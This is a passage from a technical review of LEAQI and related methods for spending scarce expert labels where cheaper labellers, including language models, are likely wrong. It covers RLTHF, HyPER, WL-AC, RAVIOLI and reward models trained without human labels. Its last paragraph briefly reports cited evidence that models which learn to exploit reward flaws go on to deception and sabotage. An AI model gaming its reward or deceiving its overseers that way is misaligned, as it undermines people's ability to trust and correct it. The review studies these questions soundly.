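As robustness checks, Brantley and colleagues separately varied the difference classifier's learning rate and b, the constant that controls how readily LEAQI seeks a label. Neither change made much difference, according to the appendix. They ran both checks only on keyphrases and Greek, not on the task where the difference classifier seems to have gone wrong. The paper reports no such check for the policy's learning rate. The values they chose for that rate and for b were the smallest they tried, so smaller ones might have worked better.

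Simulations can overstate or understate the value of active learning. Margatina and Aletras point out that researchers can rerun an experiment, whereas a real project can spend its labelling budget only once. They also note that published datasets are cleaner and more uniform than raw text, so an active learner has less to gain from choosing examples well. On balance, they hypothesize that simulations understate active learning's value.

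The simulated expert is also sometimes wrong. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, rechecked the news corpus and changed 7 per cent of its labels overall and 9.4 per cent in the test portion. In one sentence, the original annotators had tagged the company William Hill as a person. If a name list correctly labelled it an organisation, LEAQI would record a disagreement and, whenever it asked the expert, train the policy on the wrong answer.

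Even careful people disagree about keyphrases. Augenstein and colleagues had students label the articles and an expert label them again, and kept the expert's version wherever the two differed. Among the eight students who finished, agreement with the expert ranged from 0.45 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The simulated expert returns only the version kept in the dataset. A human annotator who wavered between two answers would give the difference classifier less consistent training examples, and none of the three experiments tests how LEAQI would perform in that case.

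## When cheaper labels can stand in for human judgment

LEAQI applies a more general principle that a limited labeling budget should go to the cases a cheaper source gets wrong, since paying a person for a label that source already gets right gains nothing. In an invented example, a heuristic labels 1,000 words and gets 200 wrong. A perfect predictor of its mistakes would send the expert only those 200. A predictor that catches 160 of the mistakes but also flags 160 correct labels would send the expert 320 words and leave 40 wrong labels in the training data.

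That would still save two thirds of the questions. But the saving is real only if the predictor needs few expert labels to learn, every answer takes about the same effort, and the expert is right.

### Predicting the mistakes

Brantley and colleagues warn that when a task has only two labels, predicting the heuristic's mistakes may be as hard as the task itself. They think the method is most promising in fields with strong rule-based systems, such as coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). Since they wrote that in 2020, language models have often become the strongest cheap source of labels. The warning applies to many of the judgments people want from a language model, such as which of two answers is better, because these have only two possible labels.

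Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues object in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (2022) that a good difference classifier may not exist. If a tired annotator clicks the wrong button on one word in ten, no classifier can predict the errors from the words. Even if a good classifier exists, finding it may take too many expert labels. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's method, this search accounts for most of the expert labels once the VC dimension of the classifiers under consideration (the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way) passes roughly 1/ε, where ε is the target error. For a target error of 1 per cent, that threshold is about 100, while a linear classifier on BERT features has a VC dimension of more than 700.

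Their alternative, WL-AC, makes no attempt to predict individual mistakes. It estimates how often the cheap labeller is wrong on the examples that are still in doubt, and asks the expert about a random share of them. It then scores each candidate classifier by an estimated loss:

(L_expert − L_cheap) × w + L_cheap.

L_expert is 1 if the candidate contradicts the expert's label and 0 if it matches. L_cheap is defined the same way for the cheap label. The weight w is 1/p if the expert answered and 0 otherwise, where p is the probability of asking the expert.

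If a candidate wrongly agrees with the cheap labeller that "Ellis" is not a name, and p is 0.1, then nine times in ten the learner does not ask the expert and the estimated loss is 0. One time in ten, the expert answers and the estimated loss is (1 − 0) × 10 + 0, or 10. The average is 1, which is the true loss. When the cheap label is right, the two losses are equal and the estimate is exact whether or not the expert answered. A good cheap labeller therefore needs few checks, and if it is wrong on a tenth of the doubtful examples, roughly a tenth of the usual questions can give the same accuracy.

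LEAQI's random checks might help more with this kind of weighting. Each check currently corrects one tag, while unchecked words with the same mistake stay in the training data at full weight. With weighting, each corrected word would also represent those unchecked words, but training would be noisier when checks are rare.

WL-AC's analysis works best if the cheap labeller's error rate is fairly even across the doubtful examples, which is not true of a name list. The algorithm also uses expert labels to measure the cheap labeller again in each block of data. In return, even if the cheap labeller is thoroughly misleading, the number of questions stays at the same order of magnitude as without one. Chen and colleagues proved this for independent examples with two classes and tested a simplified version of the algorithm on images of handwritten digits, so neither the proof nor the test involves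 sequences.

### What an answer costs

Haertel and colleagues found that reading a sentence takes a fixed amount of effort, which LEAQI's count of labelled words leaves out. If reading takes as much effort as labelling five words, then reading and fully labelling an average 14.5-word news sentence takes as much effort as labelling 19.5 words. Reading it and labelling only a third takes as much as labelling about 9.8 words. This saves about half the effort, rather than the two thirds that a count of words alone would suggest. If reading takes as much effort as labelling 15 words, the saving falls to about a third.

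A learner that accounted for reading time would group its questions by sentence. Once the expert has read a sentence, a second question about it takes little extra effort, while a question about a new sentence requires reading the whole sentence. LEAQI decides word by word whether to ask, without accounting for this difference. It also retrains after every sentence, so the expert has to remain available throughout and may have to wait between questions. The words it asks about are hard for the policy and may also take people longer to label.

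### An expert who is not sure

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, drop the assumption that the expert is always right. They cite the LEAQI paper among earlier methods that try to ask the expert fewer questions but don't guarantee a limit on the number.

In their model, the expert can give different answers to the same question, each with a fixed probability. An annotator might tag a football club as an organisation 60 per cent of the time and as a place 40 per cent of the time. The learner's goal is to match the more likely answer. The gap between the two probabilities, here 0.2, is the expert's margin.

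Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, makes a query only while its estimate of the margin could be wrong by enough to change the preferred answer. After enough answers about football clubs, the estimate settles near 0.2 and the queries stop. LEAQI's uncertainty rule has no such stopping point, because a policy that has learned the 60–40 split correctly will always have a small gap between its top two scores. If those scores are log-probabilities, the gap is about 0.4, and with b at 0.5 LEAQI would keep collecting a label 55 per cent of the time.

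Sekhari and colleagues prove limits on both the learner's losses and the number of questions it asks. Both limits increase with the number of low-margin states. Part of each also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin that counts as clear, so halving ε quadruples that part. Only the states that a noise-free version of the expert would visit need a clear margin. This matters because DAgger-style methods ask about situations the learner has created. A human driver may know exactly what to do on an ordinary road but be unsure in an emergency that the learner has steered into.

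Noise also strengthens the case for interaction. Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem in which any method limited to recorded demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them, where H is the length of the task. This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' favourable result for behaviour cloning, because they assumed a deterministic expert.

Their method has no counterpart to LEAQI's heuristic. They extend the method to several experts with different strengths, but every query goes to all of them, so the learner never chooses a cheaper expert.

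### Sending people a model's likely mistakes

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model usually learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. Another language model can make these comparisons far more cheaply, so it plays the same role as the heuristic in LEAQI.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use GPT-4o this way. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method runs in rounds:

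1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice.
3. At the very bottom, where the scores strongly contradict the label, it reverses the label without asking anyone. People label a batch of comparisons just above these.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on the cheap labels that ranked highest. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones in between.

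Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 comparisons of an AI assistant's responses, and on TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of summaries. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7 per cent accurate. With human labels for 6 per cent of the comparisons, or about 9,700, the reward model reached 89.6 per cent. On TL;DR, human labels for 7 per cent of the comparisons raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent.

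Choosing the right comparisons for people to label accounts for only part of this gain. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, which began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method went from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent in five rounds. When it did not repeat human labels or remove doubtful AI labels, it reached only 75.8, although people still labelled the targeted comparisons. With no human labels, it reached 75.7. Targeting helped only when the method also kept the remaining AI labels from outweighing the human corrections. LEAQI cannot do this, because it keeps a training label for every word it selects.

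The "human" labels came from existing datasets, as in LEAQI's experiments, but Xu and colleagues revised them first. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label its scores contradicted, which was 25 per cent of them for HH-RLHF and 20 per cent for TL;DR. They considered many of these to be annotation errors, and a language model trained on the revised labels performed better. But they then treated the revised labels as the truth in all the experiments. Because the revisions followed a reward model's scores, they made the labels easier for reward models to predict, so 89.6 per cent probably overstates how well the method would match actual people.

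RLTHF shares LEAQI's central idea of asking people for labels where the cheap source is probably wrong, though Xu and colleagues do not cite LEAQI. It looks for cheap labels that conflict with the general pattern of the other cheap labels, rather than training a difference classifier on cases where the two sources disagreed. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, the mistake becomes part of the pattern and the wrong labels rank among the most trustworthy. RLTHF has little protection against this form of false agreement. People check a sample of the top-ranked labels at the start, but the sample is under 0.1 per cent of the data. That is enough to catch a general misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily miss a consistent error on one kind of prompt.

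### Choosing a mixture

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 comparisons with labels from both people and a language model. They used these to train a model that predicts how well a reward model will perform after training on a given mixture of human and language-model labels. Their method, HyPER (Hybrid Preference Router), does not assume that human labels are better.

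*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) predicts how well a mixture of human and cheaper labels will work from the number of comparisons of each kind that people label. One kind is comparisons with long prompts, and another is those with very similar responses. The method simulates many possible mixtures and picks the one with the best predicted result. On the original dataset, a mixture with about 37 per cent human labels did better than human labels alone.

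Miranda and colleagues report that the mixtures beat either source alone by 7 to 13 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2 to 3 per cent. The smaller figure is probably a better estimate of what a new user would gain, because the prediction model was trained to forecast RewardBench scores.

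Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need human labels, and that complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. LEAQI would send the expert any selected case where it predicts that the expert and the heuristic will disagree, even if the expert's answer is no more reliable.

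Like LEAQI, HyPER uses features of each case to choose between an expensive source of labels and a cheap one. It avoids one-sided feedback because its training examples have labels from both sources from the start. Those examples are also its main expense, since someone has to pay for thousands of human labels before the routing can save any. The routing saves labels only if it carries over to new data, as Miranda and colleagues found it did. HyPER also fixes the mixture of labels before training the reward model, whereas LEAQI adjusts which questions it asks as the policy learns.

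### Labelling everything cheaply

When a source is cheap enough to label the whole dataset, human training labels may not be worth buying. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues tested this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) on the task of detecting hostility towards immigrants, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy, in German TikTok comments. They paid crowdworkers $316 for 3,800 training labels, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28.

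One of the four text classifiers scored 0.726 (the average F-score for the two classes) when trained on the human labels and 0.771 when trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels. Two others also did better with GPT-5.2's labels, while the fourth did better with the human ones, scoring 0.740 compared with 0.718. Active learning with 530 human labels cost $44, more than GPT-5.2's labels for the entire pool, and gave lower scores on all four classifiers. It also didn't reliably beat choosing comments at random, though a language model had already removed comments on other topics, which left less room for active learning to help.

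Hakimi and colleagues never combined human and model labels in one training set, so they did not test LEAQI's idea directly. For comments about border control, the share labeled hostile was 45 to 63 percentage points higher in every version of the model labels than in the human labels. A difference classifier like LEAQI's could probably learn this kind of mistake, because the topic is visible in the text.

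Classifiers trained on model labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14 per cent of their errors with confidence above 90 per cent. The range was 11 to 30 per cent with GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 per cent with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model. LEAQI consults its difference classifier only about words on which the policy is unsure, so if training on model labels makes the policy confidently wrong, many of its mistakes will never reach the difference classifier.

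Hakimi and colleagues still relied on human judgment to test the classifiers, scoring each one against 1,200 comments that at least three crowdworkers had labelled. The crowdworkers often disagreed, but a specialist who relabelled 120 of the comments matched their majority on 88 per cent of them. Without the crowdworkers' labels, the researchers could not have discovered the excess flagging on border control.

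### A stronger model as the scarce expert

The costly source can also be a model. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, trained a small language model to carry out tasks on websites, with GPT-4o as its teacher. When the small model fails a task, their method looks up similar past failures and calls GPT-4o only if GPT-4o often solved those. GPT-4o solved 84 of 125 tasks on one benchmark and 73 of 150 on the other, so without this check many calls would produce nothing to learn from.

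Together with a method for trimming the training examples, this reduced calls to the teacher by 22.6 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable. The small model solved three more tasks than before in one of the four comparisons and two to four fewer in the others.

Like LEAQI, the method uses an expert selectively, but it has no cheaper source of labels, and it predicts where the expert will succeed. It also has the one-sided feedback problem, because when it skips a call, there is no way to tell whether GPT-4o would have solved the task. The method partly remedies this by always making the call when it has little evidence from similar tasks. But it makes no random checks once the evidence looks sufficient, so an early run of failures could stop it from calling GPT-4o on a whole type of task for a long time.

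### Reward models without human labels

Brantley has since co-authored *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training reward models without human labels. The team split passages of ordinary web text about mathematics in two and trained the reward model to score each passage's true continuation above continuations from other passages. A batch of 32 passages provides 992 such comparisons at almost no cost.

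Training on 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) raised a model's average score on RewardBench v2, a harder version of the benchmark, by up to 7.7 points. Scores rose by up to 16.1 points on mathematics and up to 5.4 on safety, although the training text had nothing to do with safety.

The benefit was less clear when Fan and colleagues used a reward model to train another model. One small language model solved 26.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems before training and 42.0 per cent after training with the web-text reward model. But it solved 39.9 per cent when trained with the same reward model from before that model was trained on web text, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new method. Training with a reward model built from 26 million curated comparisons raised the score to 43.9 per cent.

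LEAQI asks for fewer expert labels but keeps the expert as the standard, whereas Fan and colleagues' training has no expert, so a person has no chance to correct a consistent error. If training on web text rewards the wrong thing, more text won't help. They acknowledge this danger in their introduction, citing evidence that models which learn to exploit flaws in a reward can go on to deception and sabotage. They present the method "not as a replacement for human feedback" but as a way to reduce its cost. They also propose combining it with human labels as a next step, which would again require deciding which comparisons to give to people.
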